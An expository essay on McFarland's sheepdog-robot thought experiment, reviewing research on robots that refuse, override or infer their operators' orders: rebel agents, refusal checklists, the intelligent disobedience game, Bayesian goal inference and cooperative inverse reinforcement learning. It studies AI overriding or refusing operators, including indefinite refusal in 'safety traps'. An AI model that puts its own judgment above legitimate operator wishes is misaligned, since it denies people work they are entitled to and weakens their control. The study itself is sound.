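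People can also assign responsibility without deciding any of this. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a machine should give its reasons when it refuses a command, and that in many cases the user should then be able to insist, provided they understand the consequences and accept liability. A sheepdog robot built to their design would have told the shepherd that going faster would break up the flock. If the shepherd had insisted, the loss of the sheep would have been the shepherd's responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, Boland (2025) calls for safety evaluations that go beyond obedience and assess a system's ethical judgement. Such an evaluation would have to distinguish a robot that had judged the situation well from one whose timer happened to run out at the right moment.

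McFarland thinks that a robot could be accountable for its behaviour only if it had values of its own, in addition to those of its designer. It might adjust its values by learning, but he holds that this learning would have to depend on some initial values that could not change. Dennett objected that engineering does not require such fixed values. It may be unwise to build a robot that could eventually undo even its designers' values, but it is possible. He suggested that this may also be the only way to make a robot that could deserve punishment or reward for what it does.

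By Dennett's standard, the type-II robot would not be accountable for leaving the lame sheep behind, even if it had understood the shepherd perfectly. It may have put the shepherd's wish above the flock because its designer ranked them that way, and it may have been unable to rank them differently. To deserve blame for abandoning the sheep, a robot would need to be able to give up that ranking too, and its owner then could not be sure that it would keep caring what shepherds want.

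## Robots that override a rule without any model of the operator

McFarland did not describe the type-II robot's program, but engineers can still ask how little a robot would need to behave as it did. Herding is a good place to start, because people have used machines to herd real and simulated animals since the 1990s, with short rules that don't refer to what a person wants.

### Ducks and a robot called Rover

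The Robot Sheepdog Project built a wheeled robot called Rover. *Experiments in automatic flock control* (Vaughan, Sumpter and colleagues, 1999) describes how Rover moved twelve ducks around a circular arena seven metres across. Rover could travel about twice as fast as a duck and had a soft plastic bumper on rubber springs to avoid hurting them. An overhead camera gave the software the positions of the robot and the flock. The team found no fast, reliable way to track individual ducks, so the program treated the flock as a single blob with a centre.

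The control rule adds two movements together:

Rover's movement = K₁ × d × (direction to the flock) − K₂ × (direction to the goal)

Here d is the distance from the flock to the goal, and K₁ and K₂ are numbers the engineers set in advance. When the ducks are far from the goal, d is large and the pull towards the flock is strong, so Rover approaches them. The other term always pushes Rover away from the goal, which sends it round to the far side of the flock. The ducks move away from the robot and so towards the goal. As they get there, d shrinks and the pull weakens until the push is stronger, so Rover backs off and leaves the ducks to settle.

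The team first tried the rule on simulated "ducklets", which stay close to one another without colliding and keep away from walls and the robot. According to the Oxford University Computing Laboratory, the team relied on expert duck herders to judge whether the simulation looked right. The flock's average distance from the goal was 1.8 metres in nine simulated three-minute runs and 1.67 metres in seven runs with real ducks. These averages include the time Rover spent fetching the flock, so the ducks generally ended up closer than these distances. Sometimes they ran past the goal and Rover had to bring them back. The engineers could fix this by adjusting K₁, but the best setting varied from flock to flock and from day to day.

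Rover was goal-directed in McFarland's sense, since it stored the goal's position and used it to steer. But the goal was a random point on the edge of the arena, and the program contained nothing about the people who had picked it or why they might want ducks there. Rover had no rule for keeping the flock together, because the ducks did that on their own. A duck that dropped behind would have affected the robot only by shifting the centre of the blob.

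Vaughan and colleagues considered how a better robot might handle stragglers. The camera system could measure the radius of the flock, and a sudden increase would suggest that the flock had split. The robot could then back away to let the animals regroup, since separation distresses them. They added that a split might sometimes be desirable, for example to isolate an animal that needed a vet. This resembles the shepherd's situation with the lame sheep. A designer could program either response as a condition on the radius, and the designer would choose between them.

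### Driving and collecting

Unlike Rover, a sheepdog has to deal with individual animals. *Solving the shepherding problem* (Strömbom, Mann and colleagues, 2014) proposes a model in which a simulated shepherd switches between two rules. If every sheep is within a certain distance of the centre of the flock, the shepherd heads for a point directly behind the flock, opposite the target, and drives the flock forward. If any sheep is further out, the shepherd heads for a point behind the furthest one and pushes it back towards the centre. The shepherd also stops if it gets too close to any sheep, because a dog that rushes in tends to scatter them.

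The distance threshold for switching between driving and collecting grows with the size of the flock. It equals the spacing sheep keep from one another multiplied by the number of sheep to the power of two thirds, which is about 13 metres for 46 sheep that keep a metre apart.

The number 46 comes from a real flock of merino sheep on a farm in South Australia. The researchers fitted GPS loggers to the sheep and a trained Australian Kelpie, and recorded the dog bringing the flock to the gate three times. The dog had little guidance beyond the command "bring them home". Its behaviour resembled the simulated shepherd's: it was most often about ten metres from the centre of the flock, and it divided its time between driving and collecting in similar proportions.

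The simulated shepherd also weaved from side to side behind the flock, as working dogs do. Earlier modellers had programmed this movement, but Strömbom and colleagues had not. While the shepherd drives the flock, sheep at the edges drift outwards. When one of them passes the limit, the shepherd goes to that side to collect it, and meanwhile a sheep on the other side may drift too far. The program only compares one distance with one limit, although an observer might well say that the shepherd was watching both flanks.

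This doesn't establish that the Kelpie used the same two rules. One dog on three runs is a small sample, and different programs could produce similar distances. *Emergent Strategies for Shepherding a Flock* (2022) uses a different kind of program, which specifies no herding rules and only has the shepherd try to keep the herd together while moving it. Three recognisable styles of herding still appear, which the paper calls driving, droving and mustering. The style depends on the size of the herd and the speed of the shepherd.

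A robot with only the driving and collecting rules would have gone back for the lame sheep each time it fell too far behind. But Strömbom and colleagues also tried a version for flocks too big to manage at once, in which the shepherd attends only to the twenty nearest sheep and ignores any in a blind zone behind it. It brings in one group and then returns for another. With 201 sheep, this version worked in 56 of 100 runs, and in the failures the shepherd typically got stuck between groups.

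The blind zone offers a simple explanation for the end of McFarland's story. If the sheepdog robot has one and accelerates past the lame sheep, it can no longer see that sheep and stops counting it as part of the flock. "Keep the flock together" then applies only to the others, so the robot rounds them up. It may look as though the robot chose which sheep to give up, but this explanation requires no such choice.

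### Splitting a small flock

McFarland's shepherd had only a few sheep, and small flocks are harder to control than large ones. Chakrabortty and Bhamla (2024), in *Controlling noisy herds*, studied sheepdog trials, competitions in which a dog and its handler control five sheep or fewer. A lone sheep runs from a dog, and a sheep in a large flock pushes towards the middle, but in a small flock each sheep keeps switching between fleeing the dog and following the others. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Sheepdogs Reveal a Better Way to Guide Robot Swarms*.

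Sheepdog trials include a task called shedding, in which the dog and handler split the flock, typically into groups of three and two. Leaving sheep behind is therefore an ordinary skill for a sheepdog, though in a trial the dog has practised it and has the handler's help.

Chakrabortty and Bhamla recorded which way the sheep were facing in 21 videos of trials and modeled how they turn. A simulated sheep may turn at random, copy another sheep or react to the dog. The model's two main quantities have names borrowed from shepherds. Pressure is the dog's influence on a sheep facing it, divided by the influence of the other sheep. Lightness, which runs from 0 to 1, is how strongly a sheep reacts to the dog when standing side-on to it, compared with when facing it.

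Light sheep were the easiest to herd, because they quickly turned away from the dog and kept facing away. They were hard to split, because they panicked one by one when the dog and handler stood on either side of them. Heavy sheep tended to stand side-on and switch direction together, which gave the dog and handler brief openings. In the simulations, splitting was easiest at a lightness of about 0.1. More pressure made a flock line up for herding sooner but didn't keep it lined up for longer, since that depended only on how often the sheep turned at random.

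According to Scientific American's *What AI-herding scientists can learn from watching ‘sheepdog YouTube’*, a good dog waits until all the sheep happen to face the right way and then chases them at once. When they break formation, the dog pauses until they line up again.

This suggests another reason for the sheepdog robot's pause after the second order. A robot waiting for a gap between the lame sheep and the others would do nothing visible for a few seconds and then speed up sharply, without a third order. The length of the pause would depend on the sheep, not on how long the robot had spent reasoning about the shepherd. But a robot would wait for a gap only if it were already trying to split the flock, contrary to its standing rule. The behaviour of small flocks could therefore explain when the robot broke away, but not why it did.

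### The accumulator robot

The accumulator robot is an invented example that supplies this missing part as simply as possible. It is a type-I robot with one addition. Its designer has set the penalty for leaving a sheep behind at 10 units. Each order the robot has not carried out adds 1 unit per second to a running penalty for ignoring the shepherd. When the running penalty reaches 10, it equals the penalty for leaving a sheep behind, and the robot speeds up.

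Suppose the shepherd orders it to go faster at 0 seconds and again at 4 seconds.

| Time | From the first order | From the second order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 seconds | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 seconds | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 seconds | 7 | 3 | 10 |

After the first order, the robot speeds up slightly, finds that the flock is starting to stretch, and slows down again, as a type-I robot would. The second order has no visible effect, because the robot is already going as fast as the lame sheep allows. Three seconds later the total reaches 10 and the robot breaks away. If it has a blind zone, it then rounds up the rest of the flock, and so does everything that McFarland's robot did.

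If the second order comes s seconds after the first, the total at time t is t + (t − s), which reaches 10 when t = (10 + s)/2. The pause after the second order is therefore (10 − s)/2 seconds. A shepherd who repeats the order after two seconds has to wait another four, but one who repeats it after eight seconds has to wait only one. The same sum determines both pauses, though the more patient shepherd might wrongly conclude that the robot had been working out what the order meant and only needed a reminder. A shepherd who gave one order and walked off would also lose a sheep, ten seconds after giving the order.

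A functionalist might reasonably say that the running total represents how much the shepherd wants speed, which would make it a crude model of the operator. People repeat orders that matter to them, so the total rises faster when the shepherd wants something badly, and the robot acts on it. But the total does not represent a wish to leave the lame sheep behind. It would reach 10 at the same moment if all the sheep were healthy and the shepherd were only in a hurry to get home. Only the shepherd, and perhaps the designer, connects the repeated orders with the lame sheep.

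The accumulator is simple, but researchers have considered designs much like it. *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) presents a framework for "rebel agents", AI systems that can object to goals or tasks that others give them. Aha and Coman ask whether such an agent should have a threshold for rebelling, and illustrate the idea with one line of code, "if (discontent > 5) rebel();". They also mention more elaborate triggers, such as checking a set of conditions or predicting the results of an action. They note that the agent and the person it rebels against usually have different information. That is true of the shepherd and the accumulator robot, but the robot has information only about flocks and elapsed time.

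### Refusal by checklist

A robot that checks orders against a set of conditions can refuse them more selectively than one that relies on a running total. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) presented a mechanism that lets a robot reject an instruction and explain why. The robot applies five tests to the instruction.

- Knowledge: does it know how to do what the person has asked?
- Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
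- Priority and timing: can it do it now, given its other goals?
- Social role: does its relationship to this person oblige it to do it?
- Permissibility: would doing it break a rule, such as a rule about safety?

Linguists call such requirements felicity conditions. According to EEJournal's *Researchers teaching robots how to best reject orders from humans*, they concern whether the hearer not only knows what the words mean but also understands what someone is asking and can do it.

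In the best-known demonstration, a person tells a robot standing near a ledge to walk forward. The robot declines because that would be unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot walks. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that the robot's refusal reverses the order of two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put obedience to humans above self-protection.

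The robot only needs to treat the promise to catch it as a fact about what will happen if it walks off the ledge, although the exchange looks like a negotiation based on trust. Once it expects to be caught, walking forward no longer fails the safety test. The program doesn't have to work out why anyone would want a robot to walk off a ledge, which is probably the first thing a person would ask. If it accepted the promise, it would walk just as readily for someone who intended to let it fall.

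The test of social role is a partial exception, because a robot that uses it must represent who is giving the order and what that person is entitled to ask. The robot can do this without representing what the person wants.

Scheutz's robot has a general rule that lets it refuse an action that could cause harm. In The Conversation, he describes a case where a checklist isn't enough. A child pretends to play catch with a robot in front of an open window, then ducks so that the ball flies out. The throw would be harmless if the child really meant to catch the ball, so Scheutz writes that a robot has to consider the intentions of the people instructing it as well as the outcomes of its actions. A robot without a model of the operator can still refuse orders, but it will sometimes refuse the wrong ones.

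The checklist also explains only part of the sheepdog robot's behaviour. It shows why the robot did not carry out the two orders, since going faster would have broken the rule about the flock, but not why it changed course three seconds later when nobody had told it anything new. To explain the change of course, one of the checklist's answers would have to change with time or with the sheep's position.

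### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

Hornig and Mirsky (2026) studied refusal mathematically in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* and found that it can be the best policy for an assistant that knows nothing about its operator's goal. Their game has a leader and a follower, modelled on a blind person and a guide dog. The leader proposes an action, and the follower either obeys, in which case the action happens, or disobeys, in which case nothing changes. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

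The leader knows which actions would reach the goal, but only the follower can tell whether any of the other actions is harmful. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm. The payoffs below include the penalty for obeying a harmful order that appears in the version for training artificial agents.

| What the leader proposes | Leader's payoff if the follower obeys | Follower's payoff for obeying | Follower's payoff for disobeying |
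|---|---|---|---|
| An action that reaches the goal | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A harmful action | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Any other action | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The game is easy to solve when it lasts one step. The follower does better by disobeying harmful orders and obeying all others, and the leader can predict this. If some action reaches the goal, the leader proposes it, the follower obeys, and the leader gets 1 and the follower 0. If no action reaches the goal, the leader gets 0 whatever it proposes, because the follower blocks harmful actions and harmless ones earn the leader nothing.

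The follower's payoffs are the same for an action that reaches the goal as for any other harmless action, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the designer does not have to reward the follower for reaching the goal, and that the follower can concentrate on safety without knowing what the goal is. An assistant can therefore refuse the right orders, for the operator's benefit, without knowing where the operator wants to go.

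Longer games introduce what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, which are groups of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the group. The leader stays safe but never reaches the goal. The follower scores fairly well there because it earns a point each time it blocks a harmful order, and the leader, who cannot tell which orders are harmful, may keep giving them.

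Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can prevent this by persistently proposing actions that reach the goal, since the follower loses a point whenever it refuses one. They reason backwards from the goal to conclude that two optimal players will reach it in a finite number of steps if it is reachable. The argument is convincing when the goal is one step away, but less so earlier in the game, when the leader can't distinguish a useful step from a harmful one. A follower might then give up one point to block a useful step if this led to a trap in which it could earn many more. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show what artificial agents would learn to do in such a position.

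Something like a safety trap occurs in McFarland's field. A type-I robot would refuse indefinitely to go faster, which would keep the flock together with the lame sheep in it. This is not strictly a trap, because "go faster" would give the shepherd what he or she wants, and the robot refuses because its designer classed the loss of a sheep as harm. A follower in the game would not refuse an order twice and then act on it, since the game assumes that the harmful actions stay the same. The accumulator robot is a much cruder design, but it better reproduces this change from refusing to obeying.

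The game also leaves out the hardest part of the follower's job, deciding what counts as harm. A designer can classify crossing a road in front of a car as harmful in advance, because it is bad for nearly everyone. Losing a sheep is usually bad for a shepherd, but there are occasional exceptions that depend on what the shepherd wants. In discussing related research, Hornig and Mirsky say that an assistant must model human intentions and knowledge to assess risk accurately. Their follower manages without such a model because the risk assessments are built into the game.

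### What follows for the type-II robot

The accumulator robot has no model of the operator, yet it overrides its rule and does what the shepherd wanted. A robot can therefore override a rule, even aptly, without such a model. It is a mistake to infer from the events in the field that the type-II robot must have understood what the shepherd wanted.

An accumulator could behave as the type-II robot did, but this doesn't show that the robot was one. The close match between the accumulator and the story isn't evidence either, because the costs of 10 and 1 come only from the story, and two free numbers can be set to fit almost any single delay. A designer could just as easily adjust a robot that works out what the shepherd wants so that it takes three seconds to do so.

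The likelihood of each explanation depends on facts the shepherd did not have. If the manufacturer sold only robots with timers, there would be no good reason to think this one had a model of its operator, however well it had behaved. If the manufacturer sold robots that could follow a conversation about sheep, such a model would be a reasonable guess. The robot's record would also matter, because an accumulator would have abandoned even a prize ewe with a stone in her foot after the same seven seconds.

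## Robots built to work out what the operator wants

The accumulator robot counts orders but has no information about why a shepherd gives them. A robot with a model of its operator treats the same orders as evidence of what the operator wants. People with different wishes tend to give different orders, so a robot that knows which orders go with which wishes can infer the wishes from the orders, usually with Bayes' rule.

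### From an order to a wish

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence. You take the probability that the hypothesis had beforehand (the prior), multiply it by the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood), and divide by the overall probability of the evidence. The result is the posterior. For a wish w and an order o:

P(w | o) = P(o | w) × P(w) / P(o)

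The vertical bar means "given". P(o) is the sum of P(o | w) × P(w) over every wish the robot considers, which makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The goal-inferring robot, like the accumulator robot, is an invented example with illustrative numbers. Its program lists two possible wishes: the shepherd wants the lame sheep left behind, or wants to keep the whole flock. Shepherds rarely want to lose a sheep, so the first wish has a prior probability of 0.05 and the second 0.95. The flock is already going as fast as its slowest member can. A shepherd who wants the lame sheep left behind still says "faster" with probability 0.8, while one who wants to keep the whole flock says it with probability 0.16, perhaps out of impatience. The robot overrides its standing rule when the probability of the first wish exceeds 0.5.

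| | Leave the lame sheep | Keep the whole flock | Posterior for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any order | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| After one "faster" | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.152 | 0.04 / 0.192 = 0.21 |
| After two | 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.152 × 0.16 = 0.0243 | 0.032 / 0.0563 = 0.57 |

The robot therefore holds its pace after the first order and leaves the sheep after the second.

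Now suppose a storm is coming. Any shepherd would want to hurry, so "faster" is equally likely under both wishes. Each order multiplies both columns by the same number, so the posterior stays at 0.05 however often the shepherd repeats it. The robot keeps the flock together, whereas an accumulator robot would abandon the sheep after enough repetitions.

The table treats the second order as new evidence, but it may not be. A shepherd who thinks the robot has not heard him will repeat the order regardless of what he really wants, and in that case the posterior should stay at 0.21. McFarland's shepherd had seen the robot speed up slightly and slow down again, so he had reason to think it had heard him, which makes his repetition more informative.

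The limit of 0.5 is also a choice. It is right if the two mistakes are equally bad, but losing a sheep that the shepherd wanted is probably worse than keeping one that he didn't. If losing it is four times as bad, the robot should act only when the probability passes 0.8. It would then wait for a third order, which would raise the probability to 0.87.

### Inverse planning

The designer of the goal-inferring robot chose the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.16 by hand. A more principled method, inverse planning, calculates them from a model of how people plan. The model predicts what a fairly sensible person with a given goal would do, and the robot works backward from what the person did to infer the goal.

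A common version makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where value measures how well the action serves the goal and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the shepherd can either say "faster" or say nothing, and β is 1. The probability that he gives the order is 0.8 if it is worth 1.39 units more to him than silence, and 0.16 if it is worth 1.66 units less. Doubling β changes these probabilities to 0.94 and 0.035. A single order then raises the posterior to 0.59, so a robot that assumes a more careful shepherd will leave the sheep one order sooner.

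Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether models of this kind infer goals the way people do. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated dots, which the researchers described as aliens, moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien went round the wall, viewers thought it was less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same detour did not make that goal seem less likely. The viewers considered what the alien could have done but didn't. The goal-inferring robot similarly considers how rarely a shepherd who wanted the whole flock would have said "faster".

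The best model, in which the alien could change its goal along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with the viewers' ratings. But a simple rule, that the alien's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. In a second experiment, people judged the alien's earlier goals after seeing its whole path, and the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. The difference in the first experiment came mostly from a few trials in which the latest movement was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. So inverse planning describes people's judgements well, but in most ordinary cases a much cruder method gives nearly the same answers.

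The models also assumed that the alien knew the layout of its maze. A sheepdog robot that made the same assumption about the shepherd would take for granted that he had noticed the limp. If he hadn't, "faster" would not show what he wanted done with the lame sheep, and the robot would leave it behind by mistake.

### Teaching the robot

An operator who knows that a robot is learning from him may behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises them as it sees what the human does.

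The robot in this game should serve the human's wishes without adopting them as its own. If it learns that its owner wants morning coffee, it should get coffee for the owner and not for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current situation and its current probabilities. The sheepdog robot could therefore forget the first order once it had stored the probability of 0.21.

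One example shows why teaching matters. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth some number between 0 and 1 to the person, and each staple is worth 1 minus that number. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as an expert's best effort would conclude only that the person prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their own output is worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that they value the two almost equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on their own output and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

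The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the human is doing the task as well as possible, which rules out this sort of teaching. Solving the full game was slow at first. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human did teach, and the robot did better for the human by treating the human's actions as teaching.

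A shepherd who knew he had a goal-inferring robot could say "faster" to show it what he wanted. McFarland's shepherd thought he had a type-I robot, so a robot built to treat orders as teaching would have inferred more from his second order than he meant.

### When an inferring robot should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that infers its operator's preferences with one that carries out every order. In the simulations, the operator orders one of ten actions at each step. Every action has ten features, and the operator's preferences are a set of weights on those features. The operator usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake. The inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best on its estimate.

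They proved that if the robot's model of the human is right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of what the human wants never does worse, in expectation, than an obedient one. It does better unless the human always orders the best action, in which case the two robots behave identically. This is because an obedient robot carries out every mistaken order, while an inferring robot can use earlier orders to recognise when a new one is a mistake. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the human wants.

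This result reverses if the robot's model omits something that the human cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that considered too few features obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than a robot that obeyed blindly. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still learned the right preferences in the end.

For the sheepdog robot, the missing feature might be lameness. Suppose its model of shepherds includes the number of sheep brought home and the tightness of the flock, but not the health of individual animals. No combination of those preferences would justify losing a sheep, so the robot would classify every "faster" as a mistake and never carry it out. In the field it would look just like a type-I robot, even though it was inferring the shepherd's preferences.

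The method of estimation also matters. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores priors and acts on whichever preferences make the orders most probable. Milli and colleagues showed that, if the size of the weights is suitably limited, such a robot always obeys the first order when any preferences would make it the best choice. They recommend this as a way of erring on the side of obedience. This would be risky for sheep, because "faster" is more probable if the shepherd wants the lame sheep left (0.8) than if he doesn't (0.16), so a maximum-likelihood sheepdog robot would leave the sheep at the first order. Here the standing rule protects the flock from hasty obedience, a danger their comparison does not include.

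They also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have done the same thing based on an estimate of what the operator wants from each order alone. If the actions often differ, the robot's model of what the operator wants is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than an inferring robot without the safeguard when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

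### Orders in ordinary language

Real shepherds say more than "faster" and "slower". A robot using Bayes' rule needs the probability of whatever the person says, and people can say the same thing in many ways. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to supply these probabilities in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*.

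For each possible goal, their program works out a joint plan for the person and the robot. It assumes that the person will mention a few important steps of that plan, and the language model estimates how likely the person would be to describe those steps in the words they used. The program combines this estimate with the person's movements to get a probability for each goal. It then chooses the robot action with the lowest expected cost, so the robot can help before the person's goal is certain.

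In one test the person needs keys to reach one of four coloured gems. The person asks for a red key when there are three, and the robot picks the one that would help with the gem the person seems to be heading for. In another problem the person asks for one red key but needs two. The robot fetches both because it inferred from the goal behind the request that the person would need the second.

Over 30 of these problems, the program gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for a hundred human participants. The program's average fell to 0.55 when it used only the person's words and to 0.31 when it used only the person's movements. GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI that could process images, averaged 0.29, but it saw only the final frame of each animation, and its score is weak evidence about more recent models. The program also did well in a simulated household,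 where it had to work out, for example, how many forks to bring for a table with three plates.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noticed that such a robot could easily mistake its own behaviour for evidence of the person's plan. If it has been standing still, it may conclude that the plan doesn't need it, and so that the person wants something they can get alone. They prevented this by having the program update its beliefs only on what the person does. A sheepdog robot needs the same precaution. It has been walking slowly because of its standing rule, so its pace is not evidence that the shepherd wants to go slowly.

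### Five steps to an override

A robot that has inferred what its operator wants must still decide what to do about its standing rule. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) sets out five steps that a robot would need for intelligent disobedience. Its example is a guide robot whose blind user orders it to cross a road when a car is coming. The steps apply to the sheepdog robot as follows.

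- **Global objectives.** The robot must understand its standing aims. The guide robot has to keep its handler safe, and the sheepdog robot has to keep the flock together.
- **Local objectives.** It must work out what the person wants now. For the guide robot this is a destination. For the sheepdog robot it is to get the other sheep moving without the lame one.
- **Plan recognition.** It must work out how the person expects to achieve this. The shepherd's plan is to make the robot go too fast for the lame sheep.
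- **Consistency check.** It must judge whether the order conflicts with a global objective. Going faster will break up the flock, so it does.
- **Mediation.** It must decide what to do about the conflict. The guide robot might wait or lead its handler to a different crossing. The sheepdog robot might refuse, leave the sheep, or look for another way to separate it.

The first four steps fit McFarland's story well, but the fifth does not. Mirsky and Stone hold that if a plan conflicts with a strict global objective, the robot cannot carry it out and must find another. A sheepdog robot that treated "keep the flock together" as strict would never have left the lame sheep, however well it understood the shepherd. The type-II robot set aside its global objective for a local one. That makes sense only if the designer meant the flock rule to serve some further aim, such as giving shepherds what they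 usually want, and allowed the robot to break the rule when it no longer did so.

The robot could also have asked its operator. Mirsky and Stone point out that a robot guide, unlike a dog, could question its handler, and they suggest measuring how many conflicts it resolves by asking, without disobeying. They include asking in the consistency check, and Mirsky later moved it to mediation, but in both versions the robot would ask before the sheep is lost.

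In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs proposes that a robot given a forbidden order should establish whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order will break it, and still wants it done. He imagines a robot with one rule, never to knock down a tower of drink cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator gets round the rule by lying about a tower's colour or who owns it. If the robot instead believes nothing the operator says after a forbidden order, it is useless to an honest person who has merely forgotten which tower is which. Under Briggs's proposal, when the operator says "go straight", the robot points out that this would knock down the red tower, and the operator apologises.

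McFarland's shepherd met all three conditions. He knew the rule, he realised that going faster would lose the lame sheep, and he wanted that to happen. A robot that said "if I go faster, the lame one will drop behind" would have learned this from his answer, without needing probabilities.

The type-II robot might also have explained itself afterwards, but it went on herding and left the shepherd to ask its designer. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) compares the same two researchers' five steps with Coman and Aha's account of rebel agents, which includes a stage after the rebellion. The five steps end with the decision, but the paper says that a robot guide that changes the route should do so in a way its handler can understand and accept.

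### Whether this is still only calculation

One objection is that the goal-inferring robot just multiplies numbers, as the accumulator robot just adds them, and that neither understands anything. In fine weather, the goal-inferring robot is also a counter with a limit. Each order of "faster" multiplies the odds that the shepherd wants the lame sheep left by 0.8/0.16, which is 5. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 5 to 19, then 25 to 19. In logarithms, the total starts at −2.94, each order adds 1.61, and the robot overrides when the total passes zero.

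But the amount each order adds depends on how strongly it indicates the wish. In a storm an order adds nothing, because a shepherd with either wish would give it. A designer could give the accumulator robot a rule to ignore orders when a storm is coming, but it would then need another rule for nightfall, and another for a shepherd who is shouting at a different dog. An inverse-planning robot can handle all of these cases with one model of what a shepherd with each wish would do in the circumstances. This is why we can reasonably treat its total as representing the shepherd's wish, and the accumulator's as representing only orders and time.

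The figure of 0.57 also meets McFarland's definition of an explicit representation. It is an identifiable item in the robot's memory, and the part of the program that sets the speed uses it. If an engineer reset it to 0.05, the robot would stay with the flock. So the goal-inferring robot contains something that stands for what its operator wants, and overrides its rule because of it. Someone who agrees with Searle can still deny that the robot understands the wish, but the robot took account of it through the calculation.

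### The list of possible wishes

The designer of the goal-inferring robot listed the wish to lose a sheep as one of two things a shepherd might want, and the robot only decided between them. An unlisted wish has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

A short list of possible wishes can also make the robot overconfident. Suppose the designer adds a third possibility, that the shepherd wants every sheep but is in a hurry to get home. Its prior is 0.10, taken from the 0.95 for keeping the whole flock. A hurried shepherd says "faster" with probability 0.8. After two orders, the probability that the shepherd wants the lame sheep left is 0.27 instead of 0.57, so the robot does not override. The first robot was right about the shepherd partly because its designer had left out this possibility. With it included, no number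 of orders would make the robot override. A hurried shepherd is twice as likely at the start as one who wants the sheep left, and equally likely to say "faster", so the probability of wanting the sheep left can never exceed one third.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program has the same limitation. It checks every goal on a list written in advance, which contains four gems in one setting and six to twelve household tasks in the other. The researchers acknowledge that this method breaks down when there are too many possible goals.

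A more recent system does not use the list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that uses a language model to propose what a person might be making. The person says something vague, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts to cook. After each step, the language model adds and removes possible dishes and scores how well each fits what the person has said and done. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and chooses an action that would help with the likely dishes.

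Ghose and colleagues tested it in 967 simulated sessions, in which a simulated cook made one of 30 recipes that the robot had not been given. Without asking questions, the robot had the right dish among its top three guesses 98% of the time, but its first guess was right only 57.5% of the time. When it could ask questions, it asked about two per session, and its first guess was right 79% of the time with the larger of two language models. It took about three unnecessary steps per session, compared with 11 to 13 for systems that relied on a language model alone or on actions alone.

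This robot asks a question when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold set by how disruptive the interruption would be. The threshold is high just after a question and then falls. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which for two possible wishes ranges from 0 bits, when the robot is sure, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The original goal-inferring robot considers two wishes, and its entropy is 0.29 bits before any order, 0.74 after the first and 0.99 after the second. It therefore leaves the sheep when it is almost as uncertain as it can be, and when a question would be most useful.

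The evidence from real kitchens is thin, with only three trials, all with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. One participant asked for "something healthy" and began fetching vegetables, and the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. When the participant chose the bowl, the robot helped make a salad, though the participant marked one of its steps, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. Another participant asked for "something quick", and the robot started blending while there were still ingredients to fetch. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step, so a pause like the one in McFarland's field would not be unusual for a robot of this kind.

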